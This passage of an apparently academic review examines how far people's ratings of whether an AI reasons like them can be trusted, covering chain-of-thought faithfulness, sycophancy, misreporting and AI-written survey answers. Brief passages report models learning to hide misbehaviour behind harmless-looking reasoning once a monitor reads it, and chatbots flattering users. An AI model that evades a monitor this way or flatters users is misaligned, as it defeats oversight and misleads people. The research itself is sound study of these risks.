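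Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. On a long problem, the model may have to use its earlier steps to work out the later ones, so the text is part of the computation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites several studies that suggest this, along with work by Boppana and colleagues (2026) showing that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. This complicates measuring cognitive alignment, since a choice between two patients or two job applicants may need no long calculation. The model could make such a choice almost at once and then write several paragraphs that have little to do with how it chose.

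Part of the difficulty is that these models process information along many routes at once, while a written explanation can describe only one thing at a time. When Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's working for the square root of 144, the model still answered 12, presumably because another route led to the same result. Training can also make the written reasoning a less accurate account of the computation. Barez and colleagues report that when developers based rewards on a monitor of the written reasoning, models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave. Rewarding reasoning that users find familiar could have a similar effect.

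People's explanations are often unfaithful too, as the experiment with the stockings showed. Barez and colleagues defend a stricter standard for AI on the grounds that other evidence is often available to check what people say in important matters, that people do not normally undergo training that separates their words from their thoughts, and that it is acceptable to inspect a model's internals in ways that would be wrong with a person. Fairness hardly matters for measuring cognitive alignment, because a comparison goes wrong if either description is false. Even if people are mistaken about their own reasoning, the AI's explanations still need to be accurate.

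Specialists also often take written reasoning at face value, so ordinary users can hardly be expected to be more suspicious. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning. In 21.7% of them, the method or the safety argument depended on the written reasoning faithfully describing how the model worked. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers.

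### Misreading the steps

Even when the written steps affect the answer, readers may misunderstand how. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked 80 people with university degrees to read two models' working on primary-school arithmetic problems. Each of the 50 questions marked one sentence as the target and four earlier sentences as candidates. Participants had to choose the candidate whose removal would make the model write something different in place of the target. The researchers had already found the correct answers by removing the sentences one at a time and rerunning the model.

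Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. None of them got more than half the questions right. People with technical backgrounds, frequent users of AI, and people who took longer did no better than the rest. Even on the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed on an answer, the most popular choice was right only about 40% of the time.

In one problem, a man called James runs 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." This sentence depended on an earlier one, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." When that was removed, the model began to plan what to work out instead of stating the sprint length. Another earlier sentence looks like the obvious source because it restates the problem and includes the 60 metres, but removing it made no important difference, perhaps because the model could still read the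 figure in the problem itself.

The unusual task was to identify which sentence affects the wording of a later one, but a user who wants to know whether an AI reasons as she does may care only about which facts affect its decision. James's 60 metres certainly affected the final answer. Accuracy also varied by model, from 20.9% for Qwen3-32B to 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1, so some models' texts may be easier to interpret than others. Still, the experiment casts doubt on users' judgments about how an AI gets from one step to the next, which a list of relevant factors leaves out.

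### Asking a model for its weights

A user could ask a model how much each factor counts instead of interpreting its working. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurate the answers are, using a method much like the one Morris and colleagues used on people choosing homes and films.

The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, each with a different kind of choice to make and random weights for five attributes. One of them, Macbeth, was buying a flat and cared to varying degrees about features such as size and ceiling height. The researchers trained two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing the models the weights. Later, in separate conversations, they had the models make new choices for the decision-makers and asked how heavily the models were weighing each attribute.

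The weights the models reported correlated with the weights estimated from their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. For the original models, which had not learned these preferences, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01. When the researchers added training on examples of correct reports, the correlations for decision-makers not in those examples rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The added training also raised the correlations for choices the models had not been specially trained to make, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

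These results compare well with those for people, whose average correlations ranged from 0.57 for films to 0.86 for homes. But without the extra training, the reported weights account for less than a third of the variation in the actual ones (0.54² ≈ 0.29). *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* similarly found that models often name the wrong attribute as decisive. The researchers also asked only about weights, so the experiment does not show whether models can describe how they combine attributes, which people had more trouble doing.

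It is also unclear whether these reports come from anything like introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on the model's internal states and not just on its input, and the model must represent those states as its own, not merely be affected by them. Singh and colleagues re-examined two other kinds of experiment that seemed to show introspection and found the evidence insufficient in both.

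In one kind of experiment, models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal activity. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict the labels just as well from the input alone. In the other kind, models had to detect whether researchers had tampered with their internal activity. Some models could do this, but they also often reported tampering when the researchers had only added an odd instruction to the prompt, so they may have been reacting to anything unusual.

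Singh and colleagues credit Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls and do not conclude that models cannot introspect. They say the reported weights may come from stored knowledge about the model's own preferences, and Plunkett and colleagues leave the mechanism open. An accurate report is useful to someone comparing an AI's reasoning with her own, whatever the report's source. But a report based on stored knowledge would describe how the model usually decides, so it might stay the same even if something unusual, such as a hint in the question, swayed the model in a particular case.

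### Explanations that reassure whatever they contain

An explanation can also affect users simply by being there. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband et al., 2019) tested a food recommendation program with 30 people. Some received real explanations, some received none, and some received text that looked like an explanation but conveyed no information. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. The study could easily have missed a difference with so few people in each group, but it suggests that users do not always check whether an explanation tells them anything.

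Users may also overestimate how much they have learned from a real explanation. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik et al., 2021) studied this with 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online. Participants saw how much each factor had contributed to individual predictions and had to work out how the system behaved in general. They became less confident that they understood it once the researchers tested them. Users who fill in a questionnaire about how similar an AI's reasoning is to their own, without first being tested on whether they understand it, will answer while they are still overconfident.

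People can still make these mistakes when they know that an AI lacks important information. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to play hiring managers. A formula used ratings for education, experience and personality fit to determine which candidates were worth hiring, and it gave personality fit the most weight. For each candidate, participants made a decision on their own, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. They earned a small payment for every correct answer.

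In the first 20 rounds, neither the participants nor the AI saw the ratings for personality fit. In the next 20, only the participants saw them, and the researchers told the participants this. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendations, while others also saw a short or a long version of its reasoning.

| | No reasoning shown | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
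| Agreement with the AI, when it lacked personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing personality fit, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Participants took the AI's ignorance into account, since they agreed with it less often in the later rounds. But those who saw its reasoning adjusted less and gained less from what they knew. They had been told explicitly that the AI's process differed from theirs on the most important factor, yet a coherent argument based on the other two factors still swayed some of their decisions. The effect was only about four percentage points, and the experiment measured agreement with the AI, not whether participants felt that it reasoned as they did. Reasoning that persuades people despite a known gap would probably also seem more like their own than it is, but this is untested.

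Explanations do not always have such effects. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 US Reddit users a page with a built-in AI assistant that either did or did not give a brief rationale for its output. The rationale did not reliably make the assistant seem more intelligent, and it had no reliable effect on how human-like the assistant seemed or on any of three kinds of trust. The hiring experiment also had a smaller negative result, in that the long version of the reasoning was no more persuasive than the short one. A short note beside a social media post may be too easy to ignore, whereas participants in the hiring experiment watched the reasoning appear word by word before making a paid decision.

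If explanations can reassure people without informing them, ratings of explanations may be a poor measure of their usefulness. Buçinca and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. People made decisions with AI systems that explained themselves in different ways, and rated how much they trusted and liked each system. These ratings did not predict how well people performed with the systems. A rating of how similarly an AI reasons is also a subjective impression formed from an explanation, so there is no reason to assume that it is more accurate. Performance differs from cognitive alignment, though, since someone could judge correctly that an AI reasons as she does and still make poor decisions with it.

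### Agreement, warmth and flattery

Explanations are rarely complete, and users may fill the gaps with their own reasons. Keswani and colleagues cite neuroscience research suggesting that people interpret others' thinking by comparing it with their own unless they make an effort to set their own view aside. That research is about how people understand other people. If the same habit carries over to AI, a doctor who reads that a system chose a patient "on clinical grounds" will probably think of the grounds she would have used.

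Agreement makes these mistakes easier to make. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in the UK spend a few minutes discussing a controversial proposal, such as higher taxes for the rich, with a chatbot based on GPT-5. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against the proposal. When it shared participants' opinion, they rated it as more similar to themselves and as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive. When the chatbot argued for a proposal, participants' trust in it was 0.29 points higher on a five-point scale for each additional point of support they gave the proposal on a scale centred on neutral.

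The chatbot took its side because it was instructed to, so agreeing with a participant did not mean it had reached that opinion in the same way. Yet one of the four statements in the similarity scale was "The chatbot thinks like me." The other three were that it behaved like the participant, was similar to them and was like them. Cronbach's alpha for the four was 0.96, which makes the scale highly reliable. But participants answered the statements almost interchangeably, so they seem to have given an overall impression of similarity rather than a separate judgment about thinking.

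The researchers also made the chatbot either outgoing or reserved, but matching the participant's personality had little or no benefit. Introverts trusted the reserved chatbot less than extroverts did. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may have found it harder to keep a conversation going with a chatbot that said little.

A friendly manner can make an AI seem more like the user even when no opinion is involved. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied a chatbot's warmth and competence by changing its instructions. In this part of the experiment, 58 people each had 18 exchanges with it, covering every combination of three levels of warmth and three of competence. Some discussed biology or history, and others discussed relationships or healthy living.

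On a seven-point scale, participants rated the warmest version about one point more similar to themselves than the coldest. Most of the increase came between the lowest and middle levels of warmth. Raising competence from its lowest to its highest level added about 0.8 points. The average age in the whole study was about 21, and participants rated similarity in general. The result still suggests that a hospital comparing two systems could find that doctors feel closer to the friendlier one even if both systems rank patients by the same rule.

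Flattery combines agreement with warmth, and chatbots can flatter users without an experimenter's instructions. Eder and colleagues cite research showing that training on people's ratings encourages models to agree with users' stated opinions, correct or not. Users may not notice this. In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. People preferred chatbots that validated their beliefs and saw them as unbiased, but saw chatbots that challenged their beliefs as highly biased.

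The experiments on flattery did not measure whether users thought the chatbot reasoned as they did, so flattery's effect on that judgment is unknown. If it resembles the effect of agreement, ratings will be too high for an AI that adapts its opinions to each user. They could also be too low for an AI that follows a user's own method but reaches a conclusion she dislikes and states it bluntly.

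## Deliberate misreporting

Misdirection is a deliberately false report, whatever the size of the error. A doctor who denies that age affects her rankings is misreporting if she knows that it does, but another doctor may tick the same box because she wrongly believes that it doesn't.

Choices alone rarely show whether someone has misreported their reasoning deliberately or unknowingly. Keswani and colleagues imagine a hiring manager who says she values a variety of educational backgrounds, but whose decisions strongly favour graduates of elite universities. She may not have noticed, or she may know and prefer not to admit it.

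### Careless answers

Carelessness differs from deliberate misreporting because someone who ticks boxes without reading isn't hiding a view. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how common carelessness is. While developing a questionnaire on whether an AI seems to share its user's values, the researchers paid people £2.25 to watch or read about an AI system and rate 106 statements about it. They removed 88 responses (14.5%) from people who failed an attention check, averaged less than two seconds per statement, or gave the same answer more than 20 times in a row. A careful reader would be unlikely to repeat an answer that often, since some statements praised the system and others criticised it.

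That figure is only a rough guide to ratings of cognitive alignment. People probably answer 106 statements less carefully than one or two, and the checks would miss anyone who clicked at random but slowly.

Careless answers also bias the results. Random ticks on a seven-point scale average 4, so they pull any other average towards the middle. If careful users would give an AI an average of 6 and 15% of respondents tick at random, the overall average is 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × 4 = 5.7. Deliberate misreporting can move the average much further, because a user who lies can choose the end of the scale that suits her.

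### Reasons to lie

Users have several possible motives, which push the rating in different directions.

| Motive | Likely effect on the rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding reasons that are illegal or disapproved of | Down if the AI openly uses those reasons, up if it does not | Inferred |
| Avoiding blame for a decision the AI shared | Down, once something has gone wrong | Inferred |
| Protecting one's job | Down | Inferred |
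| Getting a tool approved | Up | Inferred |
| Steering how the system will change | Either way | Documented for users of a music recommender |
| Finishing a paid survey quickly | Up, if agreeing means a good match | Documented in online surveys |

"Inferred" here means that the motive follows from what users stand to gain. Keswani and colleagues warn of misdirection but give no figures for it.

Suppose a manager rejects older applicants because of their age, which is illegal in many countries. If an AI openly marks applicants down for their age, she can't say that it reasons as she does without confessing. If the AI ignores age, she has a motive to say that it reasons as she does. Her answers would make the AI that ignores age look like the closer match, even though the other one reasons more like her. Anonymity might weaken this motive, but only if she believes that her answers are anonymous.

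Users have a motive to misreport to avoid blame mostly after something has gone wrong. A doctor who accepted a recommendation that turned out badly may find it easier to say that the AI reasons differently from her than to admit that she would have made the same choice. Her rating could therefore fall even though neither she nor the AI has changed how they make decisions.

A radiologist who fears that her hospital will replace her with software has a reason to deny that it thinks as she does, while a department head who spent a year getting the software approved has a reason to claim that it does. If a survey included both, their false answers could average out close to the truth, but this would be unreliable because the balance depends on who responds.

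The best evidence on steering comes from *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024), in which 750 people listened to songs on a custom music player in two sessions. The researchers promised half of them personalised recommendations at the end. Before the second session, the researchers gave participants different descriptions of how the algorithm learned people's tastes. Those who read that it mainly used "likes" and "dislikes" pressed these buttons 1.9 times as much as those who read that it mainly used listening time. People who expected recommendations also behaved differently from those who did not on almost every measure.

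Nearly half the participants reported adjusting their behaviour on services they use in daily life. Some described misleading these services, for instance by ignoring content they enjoyed so that the algorithm would not send them too much of it. Not all the adjustments were dishonest. Someone who presses "like" more often because the algorithm counts likes may just be making her real tastes clearer.

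*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), a review published a year earlier, had predicted that strategic behaviour by users would be "relatively limited" if it existed at all, partly because people seldom think through how a complicated system will respond. The experiment suggests that they don't need to, since a one-line description of the algorithm was enough to change their behaviour. But rating an AI's reasoning differs from pressing a button on a music player, and users will have a reason to use such a rating to influence the AI only if they believe that somebody will act on it.

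### When exaggeration pays

Suppose a developer asks five users how much weight an AI should give to age when it ranks patients. The weights they want are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. If the developer uses the mean, the AI's weight will be 0.4. The last user thinks this is far too low, so she reports 1.0 instead of 0.8. The mean rises to 0.44, which is closer to what she wants.

The others can do the same. The three users who want less than 0.4 can report 0, and the one who wants exactly 0.4 can report 1.0 to balance them. The reports are then 0, 0, 0, 1.0 and 1.0, and none of the five can do better by changing theirs. The mean happens to be 0.4 again, so the AI ends up the same as if everyone had been honest. But every report is false, and a researcher who used them to study what these people think would learn almost nothing.

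If the developer uses the median (the middle value), the result is 0.3 when everyone reports honestly. If the last user lies and reports 1.0 instead of 0.8, the median doesn't change, because 0.3 is still in the middle. The user who wants 0.2 can only move the median further from 0.2. For example, if she reports 0.4, it rises to 0.4.

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin proved the general result that when a group chooses a point on a line by taking the median of its members' reports, nobody can gain by lying, whatever the others report. The result assumes that each person has one favourite point and likes other points less the further they lie from it on either side. Moulin also showed that any rule that treats all participants alike and under which nobody can gain by lying must take a median, sometimes with a few fixed values included alongside the reports. People can therefore sometimes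 gain by lying when the group uses the mean.

Users can also misreport their ratings of the match to get an AI changed. For example, a developer might plan to redesign an AI if its average rating falls below 5. If five users honestly rate it 6, 6, 5, 5 and 4, the average is 5.2 and the AI stays as it is. If the least satisfied user gives it 1 instead of 4, the average drops to 4.6 and the developer redesigns it. Her misreport would not change the median, which is 5 in both cases.

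The median has several limits as a remedy:

- It protects only a single number. If three doctors each put all their weight on a different attribute, the median weight of every attribute is 0, which leaves the AI with no way to rank anyone. Rescaling medians so that they add up to 1 ties the attributes together again, and a lie about one can then affect the others.
- It ignores how far away the minority is. The fifth user gets 0.3 whether she wants 0.4 or 1.0.
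- It assumes one report per person. If the fifth user opens two extra accounts and reports 1.0 from all three, the median rises to 0.4.
- It removes only the incentive to steer. A user who fears for her job or wants to hide an illegal reason cares about what her answer reveals, and the choice of average makes no difference to that.

### Strategic feedback in AI training

Developers of language models face a version of this problem because they train them on people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward model that scores answers according to these preferences. The developer then trains the language model to score well. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the usual way of fitting the scores ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does, at least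 when the data are unlimited and each answer can have any score. The Borda count is an old voting rule that favours the answer that wins most often against the alternatives.

Under this rule, people can sometimes get the result they want by lying. Suppose five people compare answers A, B and C in pairs. Three prefer A to B and B to C, and the other two prefer B to A and A to C. If everyone is honest, A wins eight comparisons, B wins seven and C wins none. But if the two who prefer B exaggerate their dislike of A by claiming to prefer C to it, A wins only six and B comes first with seven. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with showing that people who give feedback under this rule can have an incentive to misreport their preferences, and argues that developers should design data collection with manipulation in mind.

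Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that with one existing training method, a single dishonest participant can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, the participant disagrees strongly with everyone else and gains influence by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody.

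Kleine Buening and colleagues used a classic theorem about voting to show that any training method under which no one can gain by lying must, in the worst case, either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. With five participants, such a method may achieve only a fifth of the benefit that the best system would bring to the group. Their proposal estimates each person's preferences separately and takes a median, with an allowance for uncertainty. People then gain almost nothing by lying once each has supplied enough varied comparisons, but the method also assumes, roughly, that the system's behaviour can vary on each feature independently of the others.

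These are mathematical results about what self-interested people could do, not observations of workers lying. Most paid annotators may not care enough about the finished model to misreport. Users who will have to work with a system every day care more, and if a developer trained it on their ratings of how well it matches their reasoning, they would have a motive to misreport that they do not have in an ordinary survey.

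### False answers for money

Other false answers come from people with no interest in the subject. In *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 60,000 interviews from six sources of online survey participants. They counted respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, said they lived outside the United States, repeatedly gave written answers unrelated to the question, or approved of everything. Bogus respondents made up 4 to 7% of participants in sources where people sign themselves up, and 1% in two panels that recruited people by post from random addresses.

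Bogus respondents tended to approve of whatever they were asked about. Of those in the study, 78% approved of President Trump's performance and 84% approved of the Obamacare health care law. Some answered political questions with "Great product", apparently assuming they were doing market research. A follow-up experiment with shuffled options confirmed that those who approved of everything were looking for the positive answer rather than clicking the first one. When asked to agree or disagree that an AI's thinking is similar to theirs, such people would presumably agree.

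Bogus interviews had little effect on most results. Removing them lowered the share of people who thought the country was heading in the right direction by two percentage points in the three opt-in panels and by four on a crowdsourcing site. But the usual checks caught few bogus respondents, since 84% passed an attention check and 87% passed a check for answering too fast. The screening that Hegemann and colleagues used against carelessness would probably miss many people who give a survey just enough attention to collect the payment.

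### Answers written by AI

Respondents can now also have an AI answer for them. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that uses a language model to complete surveys as an invented person, with typing speed and spelling mistakes to match. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. It could also infer the researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported it.

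In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members' devices and behaviour over time. They also criticise Westwood for not releasing his code. One of them works for Prolific, the panel that Keswani and colleagues used for their pilot, and another formerly advised it.

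Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests on AI agents and on people they watched in person, then kept the five that best told the two apart. These included checks on typing patterns and instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. The rate on Prolific was 6%, which was not a statistically significant difference, but it was 19.6% on Qualtrics's panel and 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

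*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, an article from the news site Retraction Watch, describes a more reassuring study that found signs of AI in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and in about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and made the detection tool, which outside researchers cannot examine. The two studies may differ partly because of what they counted. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people who paste in text or look up answers could fail their tests, and the Prolific study used only participants with good records. Mechanical Turk had by far the worst results in both studies.

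An agent can evade detection, but it may not be worth running. One designer who knew all the tests in advance built an agent that Zhang and colleagues never caught. It cost $6.23 per survey, and each survey paid $1.

People who answer the survey themselves but get help with the writing are probably more common. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) found in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that 45% of participants in a pilot on Prolific copied or pasted text on a page with an open question, though not all of them necessarily used AI. They also cite an experiment in which up to 24% of workers used a language model after being asked not to.

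Most participants who have an AI answer for them do not mean to mislead anyone about the topic. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) point out in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* that someone who sends an agent to answer questions about shampoo just wants the few dollars, but the agent has never used shampoo. In a study of cognitive alignment, if a participant asks a chatbot to describe how she chooses between patients, a researcher who compares that description with an AI's is comparing two AIs. This would probably make her reasoning look closer to the AI's than it is, although nobody seems to have tested this.

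### Where a few false answers do most harm

False reports of something rare can outnumber true ones. Suppose 1,000 people rate the statement "The AI's reasoning differs from mine", and 50 of them agree with every statement to finish quickly. If 2% of the other 950 (19 people) honestly agree, 69 people agree in total. The reported rate is 6.9%, more than three times the rate among honest respondents, and nearly three-quarters of those who agree did so only to finish quickly.

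If 40% of genuine users find a mismatch, the same 50 people raise the figure only from 40% to 43%. The wording also matters because the 50 would agree with the statement "The AI's reasoning is similar to mine", and the rates of reported mismatch would then be 1.9% and 38%.

Pollsters have seen similar errors. Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud* describes an opt-in poll in which 20% of respondents under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked the question in a survey that recruited people at random by post, 3% of young people agreed. According to Pew, bogus respondents often claim to be young or Hispanic, and in a 2023 comparison of polls, the errors for these groups were nearly twice as large as for the whole population.

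Teenagers who answer as a joke can have the same effect without being paid. Robinson-Cimpian (2014), in *Inaccurate Estimation of Disparities Due to Mischievous Responders*, examined how teenagers who give false and extreme answers for fun distort comparisons between groups. Education Week (2014) recounts one of his examples, a study in which 458 teenagers said they were adopted. Later interviews with the teenagers or their parents showed that 88 (19%) were not. Those 88 had also exaggerated their drinking, truancy and other problems, so the researchers at first overestimated the risks adopted children faced. The distortion varies by question. WCER's *Mitigating the Effects of Invalid Survey Responses*, which summarizes a later talk on gay, bisexual and questioning teenagers, reports that suspect answers inflated some differences from heterosexual teenagers but not others.

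A researcher studying why some users find an AI's reasoning alien could be misled in the same way, since most of the 69 people in the example could tell her nothing about the AI. She could interview a group that small, as the adoption researchers did with their teenagers, but she would need to know who gave which answer, and users with something to hide are least likely to be honest when their names are attached.

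## Saying what others seem to want to hear

People can also lean towards the answer others seem to want without meaning to mislead anyone. Suppose a hospital's software team shows a doctor its new system for ranking kidney patients, then asks whether the system reasons as she does. Even with nothing to hide or gain, she may lean towards yes because the team plainly hopes for it and a no would feel unkind.

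Users may lean toward the answers others seem to want because of social desirability bias (wanting to look good) or demand effects (giving researchers what they seem to hope for). Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content, can have the same effect. So can politeness, when users try to spare the feelings of the system's makers or treat the system as if it had feelings that could be hurt.

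These four tendencies can bias answers in different directions. If the system openly prefers younger patients, politeness and a wish to help the study push the doctor towards saying that it reasons as she does, but her wish to look fair pushes her towards saying that it doesn't. A researcher who knows only that people like to please can't tell whether the average rating is too high or too low.

Acquiescence depends on the wording, not on the AI. In an American experiment from the 1970s, the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked half their respondents whether individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions, and the other half whether the reverse was true. About 60% of the first group agreed, and about 57% of the second. The groups were random halves of one sample, so roughly one person in six must have been ready to agree with either statement. Such people would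 distort match ratings in the same way as respondents who agree with everything to finish quickly.

### Looking good to others and to oneself

In 1984 the psychologist Delroy Paulhus divided social desirability bias into two parts. Impression management means shaping an answer for an audience, sometimes by lying and sometimes automatically. Self-deception means sincerely believing something flattering about oneself. Paulhus found that whether people answered publicly or anonymously affected impression management much more than self-deception.

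Anonymity removes only the pressure to impress other people. A doctor who adjusts her answers to make a good impression has less reason to do so once she is sure that nobody will connect them with her. But if she has persuaded herself that age plays no part in her rankings, she will give the same answer on an anonymous form, because she believes it. She is then mistaken about her own reasoning, like the people Nisbett and Wilson studied, but her error leans in a predictable direction.

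Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, similarly distinguish social image from self-image, and add fear of material consequences such as prosecution or losing a job. They also explain why respondents may doubt a promise of anonymity. Worker IDs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk once looked anonymous but could reveal who people were, and postcode, sex and date of birth are together enough to identify 87% of the US population. A hospital survey that asks for specialty, sex and years of experience could easily single out one doctor.

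To measure the bias, Bursztyn and colleagues gathered studies that checked each person's answer against a record or another independent source. False denials of disreputable behaviour were far more common than false confessions, whereas random error would have produced similar rates of both. In a study of Ugandan businesses, 85% of those that had evaded tax denied it. For admirable behaviour, such as voting or getting vaccinated, false claims outnumbered false denials. The errors were small for less sensitive facts, such as whether someone had finished a degree.

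These figures show how much answers can be biased, but not how much of the bias is unintentional. Most tax evaders know what they did, so many of their denials were probably lies. People can more easily deceive themselves about their reasoning, because it leaves no record like a tax return. A doctor, for example, can't look up how much weight she gave a patient's age.

### When a match is flattering

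The direction of the bias in a match rating depends on which answer looks good, as it did for the manager who hid her reasons for rejecting older applicants. Suppose the doctor gives age some weight and compares two systems, one that explains its choices by life-years and waiting time alone and another that says it also considers age. Based on what she knows of her own reasoning, she would rate the first 5 out of 7 and the second 6. If her wish to look fair raises the first rating by one point and lowers the second by one, she gives them 6 and 5, which reverses their order.

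Suppose that half of each shift is impression management and half is self-deception. A fully anonymous survey would remove only the impression management, leaving both systems at 5.5. Anonymity would reduce the bias, but the survey still wouldn't show which system the doctor reasons more like.

The AI's explanation may have the same bias. Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias "exceeds typical human standards"* that language models also present themselves favourably on personality tests. The user and the model may then both leave out the same unflattering factor, as in the invented example.

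What people consider admirable also varies between groups. Bursztyn and colleagues define the socially desirable answer as the one a respondent believes her own reference group thinks she should give. Surgeons who admire quick judgment may be glad to say they think like a system that relies on a few strong cues, while members of an ethics committee may prefer to say they think like one that works through every consideration. Two people who reason identically could then rate the same AI differently, and a researcher could mistake a difference in professional norms for a difference in reasoning.

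The AI's reputation also matters. A user who says "it thinks like me" is boasting a little if the system outperforms specialists, but admitting something embarrassing if it has just made the news for a blunder. Her rating could therefore change with the news coverage even if her reasoning and the system's stay the same.

### Embarrassment about using AI

Some people seem to find it embarrassing to admit that they use AI. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI Use*, tried to explain why surveys of AI use in the same setting can disagree by up to 40 percentage points. They asked 338 university students about their own use of AI and about their peers' use. Asking about peers is a standard way around embarrassment, since a student who won't admit to something may still say that other students do it. Reported use was about 30 percentage points higher for peers than for the students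 themselves.

Students may be under-reporting their own use, overestimating everyone else's, or both, as the public broadcaster KQED notes, so the gap doesn't directly measure how much they hide. A student who hears constant talk about ChatGPT may honestly conclude that nearly everyone relies on it. Under-reporting could be close to 30 points or much smaller.

Students also have mixed motives for misreporting their AI use. Kale told KQED that students don't want their peers to think them dishonest or unable to do the work, and that the matter "feels deeply personal". These concerns involve both social image and self-image. In the Chicago Booth Review podcast episode *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas mentions lecturers who threaten harsh consequences for using AI. A student who denies using it for fear of punishment is misreporting on purpose.

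The same embarrassment could lower ratings of cognitive alignment. A consultant who agrees that an AI reasons as she does may feel she is admitting that software could do her job, or that she has picked up her reasoning from a chatbot. In a company that rewards enthusiasm for AI, the pressure would be to give higher ratings. Both effects are inferences, because Ling and colleagues asked about AI use, not similarity of reasoning.

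### Preferring the interviewer's phone

*"Yours is Better!"* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) is the clearest demonstration that people favour a researcher's own technology. The researchers interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, 250 of them auto rickshaw drivers and 200 of them students at an elite scientific institute. Each man watched the same short music video on two phones and said which looked better, if either. In most interviews, the interviewer pointed to one phone and said it used her new video player.

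In the first experiment, the two clips were identical. Of 200 men, 103 preferred the clip on the interviewer's phone, 41 preferred the other, and only 56 correctly said they looked the same. Men who stated a preference favoured the interviewer's clip by about 2.5 to 1. This ratio was lowest, at 1.7 to 1, when a local woman interviewed students, and highest, at 5 to 1, when a foreign woman interviewed drivers through a translator. The differences between groups were not statistically significant.

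In the second experiment, Dell and colleagues made one clip visibly worse by cutting its resolution from 640 × 480 to 120 × 90 and halving its frame rate. One group of 50 men heard nothing that connected the interviewer with either clip. The other 50 men heard that the worse clip came from her player.

| | Preferred the worse clip | Preferred the better clip | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
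| Drivers, no connection | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers, local interviewer's clip | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Drivers, foreign interviewer's clip | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Students, no connection | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students, foreign interviewer's clip | 10 | 38 | 2 |

The drivers' preference for the foreign interviewer's clip over the better one (27 to 19) could be chance, but the rise from 4 men to 27 was statistically significant, as were the increases in the other two groups. A foreign researcher testing her own product could not have learned from these drivers that it was worse.

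Many participants explained their preferences in detail. One student who had watched two identical clips said the interviewer's player had a better frame rate. Dell and colleagues conclude that most participants really believed the interviewer's clip was better. The comments can't prove this, since a polite participant may also invent a reason. But they resemble the explanations people gave for choosing faces they had rejected. They also show that a thoughtful justification for a rating is weak evidence that the rating is right.

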